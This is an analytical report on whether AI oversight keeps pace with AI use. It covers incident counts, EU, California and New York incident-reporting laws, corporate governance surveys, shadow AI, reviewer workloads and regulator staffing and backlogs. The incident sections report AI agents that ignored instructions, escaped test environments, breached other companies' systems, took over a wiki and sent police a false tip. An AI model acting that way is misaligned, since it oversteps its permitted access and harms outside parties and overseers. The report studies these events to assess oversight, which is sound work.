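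Harms per user can also rise without each use becoming riskier. If each person used AI twice as often and the risk per use stayed the same, harms per user would double, and so would the amount of harm to oversee.

Surveys of organisations don't rely on press coverage, and they have a known number of respondents. In a McKinsey survey reported by Stanford HAI, 8% of organisations had experienced an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. Among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The increase was therefore concentrated in organisations that already had problems or had become better at finding them. These figures leave out incidents that the organisations didn't notice.

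A second, independent search could help estimate what share of AI incidents the database records. Suppose researchers search court records and find 200 AI incidents from 2025, of which 40, or 20%, are already in the database. If the database's 362 incidents for 2025 are also 20% of all incidents that year, the true total is about 1,810. Repeating the search each year would show whether the share recorded was rising.

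Comparing the two existing databases would not work as well, because both draw on the news. A well-covered event is likely to appear in both, so their overlap would make the record look more complete than it is.

### Who must report, to whom and how quickly

Mandatory reports could provide a steadier record than the news. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, added a third requirement in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow.

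| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
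| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority for imminent risks | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | The state, with a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |

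The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The last category could include a hiring tool that discriminates. DLA Piper notes that companies have criticised many of the terms as vague. The provider also decides first whether an incident is serious, so two companies could treat the same event differently. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises this difficulty of applying one threshold consistently.

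Providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the national authority, as Latham & Watkins explain in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The duty begins once the provider knows of the incident and has found at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that the provider can send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate and correct the problem.

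However, the provider may be slow to learn of harm. A bank that uses a credit-scoring program, for example, will hear complaints before the company that built it does. The Act requires deployers to tell the provider about serious incidents, but they can do so only if they recognise them as such. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, Europe will have no such reports on hiring or credit scoring before December 2027.

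General-purpose model incidents must be reported "without undue delay", but the EU's code of practice sets more precise deadlines. Companies that follow it send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. To encourage reporting, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

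California's law covers much rarer events. Its critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by loss of control of a model. They also include catastrophic harm and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Ordinary discrimination by a hiring tool would not qualify. So neither American law will produce a general count of AI harms, even if every company complies.

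### How many reports have companies filed?

The public cannot count the incident reports because the AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish the ones it receives. Much of what outsiders know comes from officials answering journalists' questions. Four events in 2026 give a partial picture.

| Event | What the Commission received |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents took over a German wiki in May | A formal incident report, on an undisclosed date |
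| OpenAI models breached Hugging Face in July | A disclosure from OpenAI |
| An OpenAI security incident known as RubyGems | No formal report when Euractiv asked |
| An Anthropic model broke into three organisations | Notice before the news became public, according to an official |

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a formal report on the wiki takeover but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the takeover became widely known only in September. If OpenAI filed the report in May, the reporting system worked and kept the event secret for months. The regulator would have learned little beyond what was already in the news if OpenAI filed it after the press coverage.

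The RubyGems case shows why missing reports are hard to count. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. It adds that the law does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be to require one. The missing report could therefore be a violation, or the incident might not have met the threshold.

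California will publish an anonymised summary of its incident reports each year, starting in January 2027. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York will have no incident reports to count until its law takes effect.

Confidential incident reports could help regulators even if the public sees little of them, because they can contain details that a company would not publish. Aviation has long used confidential reporting to learn about mistakes. But to judge whether the system works, outsiders need at least the number of reports, the types of event and the time each company took to report.

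### How authorities learned of two events

Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of July's Hugging Face breach from "a corporate blog post" (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The Commission gave a different account. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had told it about their incidents before they became public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also says that OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office. Benifei's account and the Commission's could both be true if the Commission knew in advance and Parliament did not. Benifei's remark is good evidence that lawmakers depended on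 the company's announcement, but it does not show that the regulator did.

In either case, the information came from the company responsible. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One reason may be the EU's definition of a serious incident, which might not cover a model that escaped a test if its developer stopped it before it caused harm. The regulator could then fail to learn of the near misses that would give it the earliest warning.

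The first report may also get the cause wrong. OpenAI initially treated the breach mainly as a security problem. By September it had concluded that the models were pursuing "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). To complete the tasks, the models had found methods that their developers did not want them to use. An incident count based only on the first announcement would have put the breach in the wrong category.

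The order in which events become public can also be misleading. In July, The Next Web called the Hugging Face breach the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test environment to attack another company's live systems. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the public learned in September that thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly ignored instructions and taken over the German website in May. The Hugging Face breach had looked like the start of the problem partly because the earlier event was not yet public.

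Investigation takes longer than disclosure. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies but was still assessing their answers to its questions. The Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU, which the companies' earlier disclosures had apparently left unclear. The investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January, about five or six months after the Hugging Face breach.

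It is harder to trace what American authorities knew about the breach. The FBI declined to comment on it in July, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

The second case did less damage but was harder for the authorities to detect. In July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed such events in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

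The police already had the tip, but it had been marked as spam, and nothing suggests they knew an AI model had written it. Anthropic had records that could link the tip to its model but took about two months to do so. The harm therefore dropped out of the record at the third stage and returned only because the company found it and chose to disclose it. It probably would not have met the reporting threshold under any of the four laws, since it caused no death, serious damage or catastrophic risk.

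Authorities need information from sources other than the companies. Gao describes three channels the Commission has opened: one for complaints from the public, one for businesses that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. These would help most when someone outside the company's management has seen the problem. For an event like the Philadelphia tip, the police would also need a way to tell that the sender was an AI agent and which company was running it.

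## Checking the controls inside firms that use AI

Incident reports depend on the controls inside firms. In most workplaces, those controls are also the only routine check on AI, because regulators and outside auditors reach few employers.

Internal oversight that works has six parts. Almost any firm can produce a policy document, so a reviewer should ask for records that show each control being used.

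| Control | Evidence to ask for | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| A list of AI systems in use | The list, its last update, and a comparison with network logs and software bills | A list of what the IT department bought |
| A named owner for each system | A person's name, and an occasion when she changed or paused the system | The name of a committee |
| Approval before use | Dated approvals, and proposals that reviewers rejected or sent back | An approval form |
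| Monitoring | Error rates, the limit the firm set before launch, and what staff did when errors passed it | A dashboard |
| A way to switch the system off | The timed result of the latest drill | A written procedure |
| A record of failures | The dates when each failure began, when staff found it and when they fixed it | An empty log |

The list of AI systems comes first because nobody can own, approve or monitor a system the firm doesn't know it has. A reviewer can check whether the records are true by tracing ten systems from the list through the other five controls, and whether the list is complete by picking a few tools from the network logs and looking for them on the list.

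Approval dates need checking against launch dates. If a tool went live on 3 March and its approval is dated 20 March, somebody skipped the process. This seems to be common. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) describes a poll by the audit and consulting firm EY of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. In that poll, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 47% admitted bypassing governance to meet a deadline. Among firms that put deployments through formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed deployment decisions. Neely suggests asking when a review last changed a decision. If none ever has, the process is probably untested.

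A shutdown drill should test whether the firm can keep working without the software, as well as whether the software can be turned off. Stanford HAI gives the example of an industrial control system that falls back to manual control when readings pass a threshold. An insurer that can turn off its claims software in two minutes still has to settle claims that afternoon, and it may no longer employ the people who used to settle them.

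### What the AI Index survey measured

The most widely quoted figures on firms' controls come from a survey that Stanford HAI's AI Index runs with the consultancy McKinsey. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists 759 respondents in more than 30 countries for the first wave. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) gives about 500 organisations for the second, surveyed between December 2025 and January 2026. At least a third of the first group did not answer again, so some of the apparent change may come from differences in which firms answered. The second wave's respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment, so many of them were rating their own work. The survey has no responses from China.

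Stanford HAI labels the two waves 2024 and 2025, while McKinsey labels them 2025 and 2026. Anyone who combines the two publications could mistake two waves for three years of data.

In the McKinsey survey, the share of organisations with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. That figure comes from an answer option in a question about the effects of such policies, not from a direct question about whether the firm had one, and a two-page statement would count as a policy. The direction is probably right, since ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) describes a separate poll in which the share of organisations with a comprehensive AI policy rose from 28% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. But 25% in that poll had no active policy, more than twice the share in the McKinsey survey.

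Stanford HAI's summary also says that AI-specific governance roles "grew 17%", which looks like a misreading of its own chart. The chart shows that the share of organisations where such roles have primary responsibility for AI governance rose from 14% to 17%. It doesn't show how many people hold these jobs. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) repeats the 17% as evidence that the profession is growing fast. A more useful number for a reviewer is the share of organisations where no function had primary responsibility, which fell from 9% to 5%.

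Firms' average maturity, a score for how fully they have put responsible-AI practices in place, rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-level scale. A firm at level 2 is still integrating its practices and a firm at level 3 has all the necessary ones, so the average firm, by its own account, still lacked some of the controls it needed.

The two averages are not quite comparable, because the second wave added a dimension for AI agent controls. These were among the weakest areas, with only about 30% of organisations at level 3 or above, so including them may have hidden part of the improvement. The regional scores are less reliable. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* put the United States at 2.4 in the first wave, whereas Stanford HAI gives North America 2.1 for the same wave. Unless Canadian firms scored very badly, the scores were recalculated, and North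 America's reported rise from 2.1 to 2.2 is weak evidence of improvement.

Firms also find it easier to adopt commitments than to build safeguards. In the second wave, 44% of respondents considered unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, but only 29% were actively mitigating it. A separate Stanford and Accenture survey of 1,500 large organisations in early 2025 found a similar pattern. Chief executives' support and processes for identifying risks had advanced notably, while practical safeguards such as testing systems against attack lagged behind.

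### Did firms get worse at handling incidents?

While policies spread, the share of organisations rating their response to AI incidents "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. McKinsey reports that these ratings came only from respondents whose organisations had experienced an incident. These respondents made up 8% of each wave, or roughly 60 firms in the first and 40 in the second.

The published percentages are consistent with 64 firms in the first wave and 38 in the second, so we can estimate how many firms had each rating.

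| Rating of own response | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 18 (28%) | 7 (18%) |
| Good | 25 (39%) | 9 (24%) |
| Satisfactory | 12 (19%) | 12 (32%) |
| Needs improvement | 8 (13%) | 8 (21%) |
| Insufficient | 1 (2%) | 2 (5%) |

The fall in "excellent" ratings could easily be noise. If both groups were random samples, chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time. The fall in the combined share of "excellent" and "good" ratings, from 67% to 42%, is harder to dismiss because chance would produce a gap that large only 1% to 2% of the time.

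The rise in the share of affected firms with three to five incidents comes from the same small group. By the same method, the number of such firms was 19 in both waves, so the rise is poor evidence that incidents are increasing within companies.

Lower ratings could mean that firms respond to incidents less well than before, perhaps because AI agents act faster and on more systems. They could also mean that firms now judge themselves more accurately. A company that has never had to stop a faulty system can easily believe its plan is excellent, and a few real incidents will correct that belief. Firms that have become better at detecting incidents are also more likely to be among those that answer the question.

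Response times would help to separate these explanations. If the same firms rated themselves lower in the second year but took as long to detect and stop a fault as before, they had become more realistic, whereas longer times would mean they had got worse. The published survey results contain only opinions, so they don't strongly support either conclusion, and a reviewer should ask for the response times.

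### Who knows how to stop the system?

ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and related fields, asked more than 3,400 people in those fields how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA (2026) reported in March that 56% did not know, 32% thought it would take an hour or less, and 7% thought it would take longer.

People who don't know how their firm would shut down an AI system may still work at a firm that can do it. A privacy specialist, for example, may have no idea how the operations team would stop a chatbot, even if the team could do it in minutes. ISACA's *The AI security gap* has a stronger finding: only 12% of respondents said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. A firm that has never tested a shutdown doesn't know how long one takes either,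 even if its staff give a confident answer.

*GC Risk Index 2026* (Ciccarelli, 2026) reports on a survey of about 200 general counsel and other senior legal leaders, published in November by Diligent Institute and the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The survey found that 41% of their organisations lacked a basic AI governance framework. That total includes 14% with no formal approach and 27% still developing policies (Sugue, 2026, *AI adoption outpaces governance, legal leaders warn*). About 70% of the respondents worked for organisations based in North America.

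These lawyers may not know about every control. In 47% of the organisations, the IT, security or data team is responsible for AI governance, and the legal department only advises. But 67% of legal teams review matters such as vendor terms and privacy before an AI tool goes live, so they should know whether a formal approval process exists. Only 23% of legal teams regularly brief the board or senior leadership on AI risks.

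In a 2025 survey by the US association of company directors, 36% of boards had adopted a formal AI governance framework, according to WilmerHale's *Managing Legal Risk in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Surveys from firms that sell governance

Diligent sells governance software. Ciccarelli's article moves from the survey's findings on boards to their need for a "governed, auditable environment", and anyone who downloads the full report from the *General Counsel Risk Index* (2026) agrees to receive marketing for Diligent's products. ISACA sells credentials in AI audit and security, and McKinsey and EY sell advice. All four can benefit from a survey without inventing numbers, because they choose whom to ask, how to word the questions and which answer to put in the headline.

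*AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites two surveys by companies that sell governance software. IBM found that 77% of technology executives thought AI adoption was outpacing governance. OneTrust found that 96% of business decision-makers had seen governance requirements slow or complicate an AI project. Although these findings point in opposite directions, a customer could take either as a reason to buy the software. EY (2026) announced its September survey as evidence of an "AI governance gap", although a headline saying that policies were nearly universal would have been equally accurate.

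Findings can also become overstated when other people repeat them. The audit and advisory firm Grant Thornton asked nearly 1,000 US business leaders whether their organisation could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports that 78% lacked full confidence that it could. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports instead that nearly eight in ten executives said their company "couldn't pass" one. That figure would include any executive who thought her firm would probably pass but wasn't certain.

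Definitions matter even more for incidents, because surveys count such different things that their figures should not be averaged. McKinsey's figure is 8%, whereas in Neely's account of the EY survey, 36% of firms had an AI incident with material negative effects. Infosys' *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era* reports that 95% of executives had experienced some kind of problematic incident. In another EY survey, 99% of 975 companies reported financial losses from AI-related risks, which included breaking AI regulations.

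The gap between AI adoption and controls also appears in a survey by the UK government, which had no governance product to sell. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), researchers questioned businesses between August and December 2025. About 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of that group had cyber security measures for its risks, according to *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, a summary for businesses in Northern Ireland. Alston Privacy adds that a third had no plans to introduce any. Some of these businesses were only considering AI, so the share with security measures could be higher among actual users. The question also covered only security.

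Tests of knowledge are better than self-ratings, even when the company running them has something to sell. When EY (2025) asked top executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks, only 12% on average answered correctly. Chief risk officers did no better, at 11%. EY wrote the questions and decided which answers were correct, but executives could not raise their scores by expressing confidence.

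### AI that the firm does not know about

Employees often use AI tools their employer has not approved, a practice the industry calls shadow AI. Estimates of the share of workers who do this range from about a quarter to three-quarters, largely because "unapproved" can mean several things.

The high figures come from surveys that define unapproved use loosely or count any past use. In a survey of 1,020 employees reported in HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, 76% used AI tools they had found themselves. Some of them may have had their employer's approval, since 52% said that their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that the software company PagerDuty found that 66% of office professionals had used AI tools they thought were not permitted for work. This definition is stricter, but it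 includes people who had done so only once.

Questions about current arrangements give lower numbers. Omni Calculator (2026) surveyed 918 employed Americans and found that 28% could use AI at work but lacked formal approval, while 5% had no access. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* describes a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees at large organisations, which found that up to a third used AI without IT department oversight.

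The best measure for judging risk comes from a poll of 6,500 people in seven countries by CybSafe and the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* reports that 43% shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. This measures behaviour that could cause harm, whatever the employer's rules. But CybSafe sells security software, so the survey is not fully independent. The 43% also seems to refer only to AI users, who made up nearly two-thirds of the sample. If so, about 28% of all respondents had shared such information.

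In EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), technology executives reported that 52% of department-level AI projects ran without formal approval or oversight. In EY's 2025 survey, two-thirds of companies let employees build or deploy their own AI agents in some form, but only 60% of those companies had organisation-wide policies for doing so. Roughly a quarter of all the companies surveyed therefore allowed such agents without an organisation-wide policy.

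A reviewer can estimate how much AI a single firm uses without oversight by comparing its list of AI systems with its network logs. Suppose the list has 40 tools and the logs show staff using 55, of which 30 are on the list. The list covers 55% of the tools in the logs, and the other 25 probably have no owner and no approval. Logs miss what people do on their own phones, so the firm also needs an anonymous staff survey. Employees will answer honestly only if they believe that nobody will punish them.

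### When output triples and reviewers' hours do not

Many firms rely on a person to check what AI produces. In ISACA's poll, 36% of respondents said humans approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect, 26% said humans review selected decisions afterwards, and 20% did not know how the oversight worked. These answers do not show how long reviewers spend on each item, so human approval could mean anything from a careful reading to a two-second click.

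A hypothetical insurer uses AI to draft letters about claims. Its reviewers have 120 hours a week to check 600 letters, or 12 minutes for each. If the insurer expands its use of AI and produces 1,800 letters a week without hiring more reviewers, the reviewers have four minutes for each.

Suppose 5% of draft letters contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 80% of errors when they have 12 minutes per letter and 50% when they have four. In the same total time, they could spend four minutes on every letter or 12 minutes on a random third of them.

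| Per week | Before | After, reading all quickly | After, checking a third properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters produced | 600 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Letters reviewed | 600 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Minutes per reviewed letter | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Errors in drafts | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Errors caught | 24 | 45 | 24 |
| Errors sent to customers | 6 | 45 | 66 |

Output tripled, but errors reaching customers rose more than sevenfold when reviewers read everything quickly. The insurer could still report that a human reviews 100% of its letters. A full check of every letter would take 360 hours a week, so the oversight gap grew from zero to 240 hours a week.

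Checking a third of the letters becomes the better choice if the insurer can predict which letters contain errors. With an 80% catch rate, the chosen third would have to contain at least 57 of the 90 errors for this to catch more errors than a quick read of every letter. Better AI would also help, but its error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.7% to get back to six missed errors a week with four-minute reviews.

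The catch rates in this example are assumptions, and the real ones will depend on the task, the reviewers and how obvious the errors are. A firm can measure its own catch rates by planting known errors among ordinary drafts, once in a quiet week and once in a busy one, and removing any that reviewers miss before the letters go out. It can also have a second person recheck a sample without a time limit. New York's state auditors did something similar when they rechecked companies that the city had already reviewed.

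Many firms already track the override rate, but it is ambiguous on its own. If reviewers used to correct 4% of drafts and now correct 1%, the AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading closely. Firms can distinguish the two by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch, because the number of planted errors doesn't depend on how good the AI is.

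## Comparing the growth rates

Regulators' staff, AI users and AI systems are counted in different units, so comparing them requires a common scale. Growth rates show how fast each is rising. Coverage is the number of staff per company or system they supervise. A backlog is the number of reviews still waiting. The same regulator can seem to be keeping pace by one of these measures and far behind by another.

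### Growth: is use rising faster than staff?

The growth formula for AI adoption also works for staff, with months in place of quarters. The EU AI Office grew from about 85 staff in December 2024 to just over 140 in mid-2026, about 18 months later. Its annual growth rate was therefore (140/85)^(12/18) − 1, or 39%. Over the same period, the share of US adults who use generative AI grew by 21% a year in the survey by Bick and colleagues. Staff per user rose by about 15% a year (1.39/1.21 = 1.15), so by this measure use is not outpacing oversight.

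Other series give very different answers.

| Series | Period | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, all staff | December 2024 to mid-2026 | 39% |
| AI Office, staff working on the AI Act | December 2024 to July 2026 | 74% |
| US adults using generative AI | Q4 2024 to Q2 2026 | 21% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | Q4 2024 to Q2 2026 | 33% |
| EU firms using AI | 2024 to 2025 | 48% |
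| World capacity to run AI agents | Year to mid-2026 | 360% |

The first comparison is between European staff and American users, so data on European users would be better. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that a third of people surveyed in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months. But Eurostat first asked about this in 2025, as Our World in Data (2026) notes, so a growth rate can't be calculated yet.

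Eurostat's figures for firms go back to 2021, before the AI Office existed. The nearest match is the single year from 2024 to 2025, when the share of firms using AI rose from 13.5% to 20%. That 48% increase is larger than the office's 39%, which reverses the answer. The periods still don't match, because most of the office's 18 months fell after the period the firm data cover. The 2026 figure for firms will allow a fairer comparison.

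Using agent capacity as the measure reverses the answer by a much wider margin. Epoch AI estimates that capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, so an office that started that year with 125 people would have needed 575 by the end to keep pace. Because capacity is not the same as use, this is a stress test, not an estimate of demand.

The office's growth has also slowed. It had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and 145 at the end of July 2026, which is growth of roughly 20% a year. US users grew by 18% a year over about the same months, so the office's much faster growth in the 18-month figures comes mostly from 2025. Transformer reported that the office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of 2025. That would have brought it to 160 if nobody left, but seven months after the deadline it was still 15 short.

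### Fast growth from a small base

A small regulator can grow at a high rate by hiring only a few people. The AI Office's staff growth of 39% a year amounted to 55 people. The telecoms arm of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for networks such as telecoms and energy, has almost 1,300 staff. Adding 55 people there would have increased its staff by 4%.

The time a regulator needs to catch up depends on its starting point as well as the growth rates. A regulator that has a share s of the staff it needs will catch up after ln(1/s) / ln((1+g)/(1+d)) years if its staff grows at an annual rate g and the need grows at an annual rate d. If d is larger than g, the regulator will never catch up.

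The AI Office's two enforcement teams have 72 people, or 45% of the 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommended. If the need grew by 33% a year, like assisted work hours, teams that kept growing by 74% a year would catch up in about three years. At the whole office's growth rate of 39%, catching up would take more than 15 years, and at the recent 20% the teams would fall further behind every year despite growing. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it treats 160 as the need today, while Pour Demain meant it as a target for 2030.

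### Coverage: how many companies per inspector?

With 72 enforcement staff for the 27 signatories of its code of practice on general-purpose models, the AI Office has 2.7 people per company.

Concentrating on the largest developers would raise that figure. Soares names six large signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI), plus X, which signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, which did not sign. If the 38 people in the safety team worked only on those eight companies, there would be almost five per company, but nobody would cover developers such as China's DeepSeek.

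The more than 180 signatories of the European Commission's separate code on labelling AI-generated content do not belong in this ratio, because that code concerns a different duty, much of which falls to national authorities. Dividing by them would cut coverage to 0.4. The 60 outside experts on the office's scientific panel do not belong in it either. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) describes them as advisers on two-year terms who serve national authorities as well. Adding them would raise coverage to 4.9.

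National authorities have many more organisations to oversee. Germany has published unusually detailed estimates of the staff it needs for the AI Act. *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026), a report by the German parliament's budget committee, estimates that the Bundesnetzagentur needs 35.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts. The federal information security office needs 13 specialists, a technical agency for the security services eight and the occupational safety institute five, for a total of about 61 specialist posts.

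That total is incomplete. Under the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundestag, 2026), the financial regulator BaFin supervises AI that banks use for regulated business, including credit scoring, but the committee gives no post count for this work. The federal states supervise AI in their own public bodies, and state and local authorities carry about two-thirds of the expected annual cost of €49 million. The posts are also estimates of need, and how many the agencies can fill depends on future budgets.

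The AI Office can realistically know each company it supervises. At its ratio of staff to companies, 61 specialists could supervise 23 companies. The number of German organisations with high-risk systems is uncertain, but if it is 10,000, each specialist would have to supervise about 160. Even with three times as many posts, to allow for the states, each would have more than 50. German authorities will therefore have to check a sample of organisations, respond to complaints and rely on documents that companies prepare themselves.

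Staffing at older regulators provides a rough benchmark. For decades the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has based at least two resident inspectors at almost every nuclear power plant, and other specialists visit from its regional offices. The AI Office has a similar ratio, 2.7 people per company, but that figure includes nearly everyone it has for the work. The European Commission's team for the Digital Services Act is a closer comparison. Voss reports a promise to expand that team to 200 people by the end of 2025. It supervises roughly 25 very large platforms and search engines, so each would have eight people, about three times the AI Office's coverage.

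Neither yardstick is proof that a particular ratio is right. Coverage per company doesn't account for how often AI developers release new models. A developer may release several in a year, while a reactor changes little.

### Backlog: what happens when models keep changing

Backlogs do take account of it. If systems needing review arrive at a rate of a per year and reviewers complete b per year, the backlog grows by a − b each year. Updates belong in a, because a check of last year's version may say little about this year's:

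a = new systems + (systems already in use × updates per system that need a fresh review)

Suppose an authority supervises 400 AI systems and has reviewed them all. Another 100 come into use each year, none are withdrawn, and the staff can complete 250 reviews a year. If each system needed only one review, the authority would have more than twice the capacity it needed. Now suppose that each system already in use gets one major update a year, and that every update requires a full new review.

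| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in use at year end | 500 | 600 | 700 |
| First reviews due | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeat reviews due | 400 | 500 | 600 |
| Reviews completed | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Backlog at year end | 250 | 600 | 1,050 |

The number of new systems is the same each year, but the backlog grows faster every year. A review that joins the queue at the end of year 3 will wait more than four years, and by then the version it concerns will have been out of use for a long time.

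The backlog of 1,050 checks is also larger than the number of systems in use, because some systems are waiting for checks on two or three successive versions. A sensible authority would check only the latest version of each system, which would reduce the backlog at the end of year 3 to 450 systems, or 64% of those in use. That is still a bad result, but an agency might prefer to publish the higher figure to support a request for funding.

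Shorter repeat reviews would help more than a modest rise in staff. If a repeat review took a quarter as long as a full one, the work due would equal 200 full reviews in year 1 and 250 in year 3, and the authority would not fall behind until year 4. With full repeat reviews, it would need nearly three times its staff to keep up in year 3. However, somebody would have to decide in advance which updates are minor, and a small change to a model can have large effects on what it does.

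Anyone assessing a real authority should ask how many reviews were due, how many were completed, how it counts updates, and how old its oldest open case is. A backlog may be falling only because the authority has stopped opening cases.

### The oversight lag for AI

AI's oversight lag depends mainly on which event counts as the first working oversight. In the table, the lag starts at ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Gao gives the postponed dates for the high-risk rules.

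| Event | Date | Time since ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| China requires security assessments of some public chatbots | August 2023 | About 9 months |
| The EU's AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | 1 year 8 months |
| The EU gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
| The AI Office sends its first formal information requests | 24 August 2026 | 3 years 9 months |
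| High-risk rules apply to uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | 5 years |
| High-risk rules apply to AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 5 years 8 months |

The best figure for the lag in Europe's oversight of models is 3 years 8 months, because the office used its new powers within weeks. A stricter measure could count the lag until the first binding decision, and by that measure it is already more than four years and still growing. For unreleased models, the lag may have no end date, since the Act generally exempts testing before release, as Uuk notes in summarising the New York Times investigation.

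A looser definition of oversight would give a far shorter lag. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its launch, using general privacy law. That was oversight of one risk, but it did not give anyone the power to test the model for others.

The five-year figure for the high-risk rules is probably too low. Employers and lenders used scoring software well before 2022, so counting from ChatGPT's launch starts too late for those uses. The end date is also too early unless inspectors are working by then. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), which gives German authorities their AI Act duties, appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 28 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline. From publication, the authorities have 16 months to recruit and train staff before the rules on hiring tools apply.

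### False alarms and false comfort

Comparing different parts of an organisation can understate or overstate its growth. Comparing the whole AI Office in December 2024 (85 people) with the 36 that Stan reported for one unit in July 2026 would suggest that staff had fallen by 58%. Comparing the 30 people who worked on the AI Act in 2024 with the whole office in 2026 would suggest that staff had almost quintupled. When the same group is compared over time, the staff working on the Act grew by about 140%.

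The same growth can look alarming in headcounts and reassuring in percentages. Comparing a regulator's 55 new hires with tens of millions of new AI users makes oversight look hopeless, even though no regulator needs an employee for every few users. Reporting that staff grew by 39% and users by 21% makes it look fine, but leaves out how small the office was. A comparison should give both growth figures in the same unit, along with the starting levels.

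Comparisons that mix countries are harder to spot, because reports on AI adoption often cover the United States and reports on AI law often cover Europe. A European regulator's growth should be compared with the growth of AI use in Europe, even if the available figures are older.

Counting rules as enforcement shortens the measured lag for European models from 3 years 8 months to 1 year 8 months. It also hides differences in how ready countries with the same law are to enforce it, as Marcelin's count of national contact points showed.

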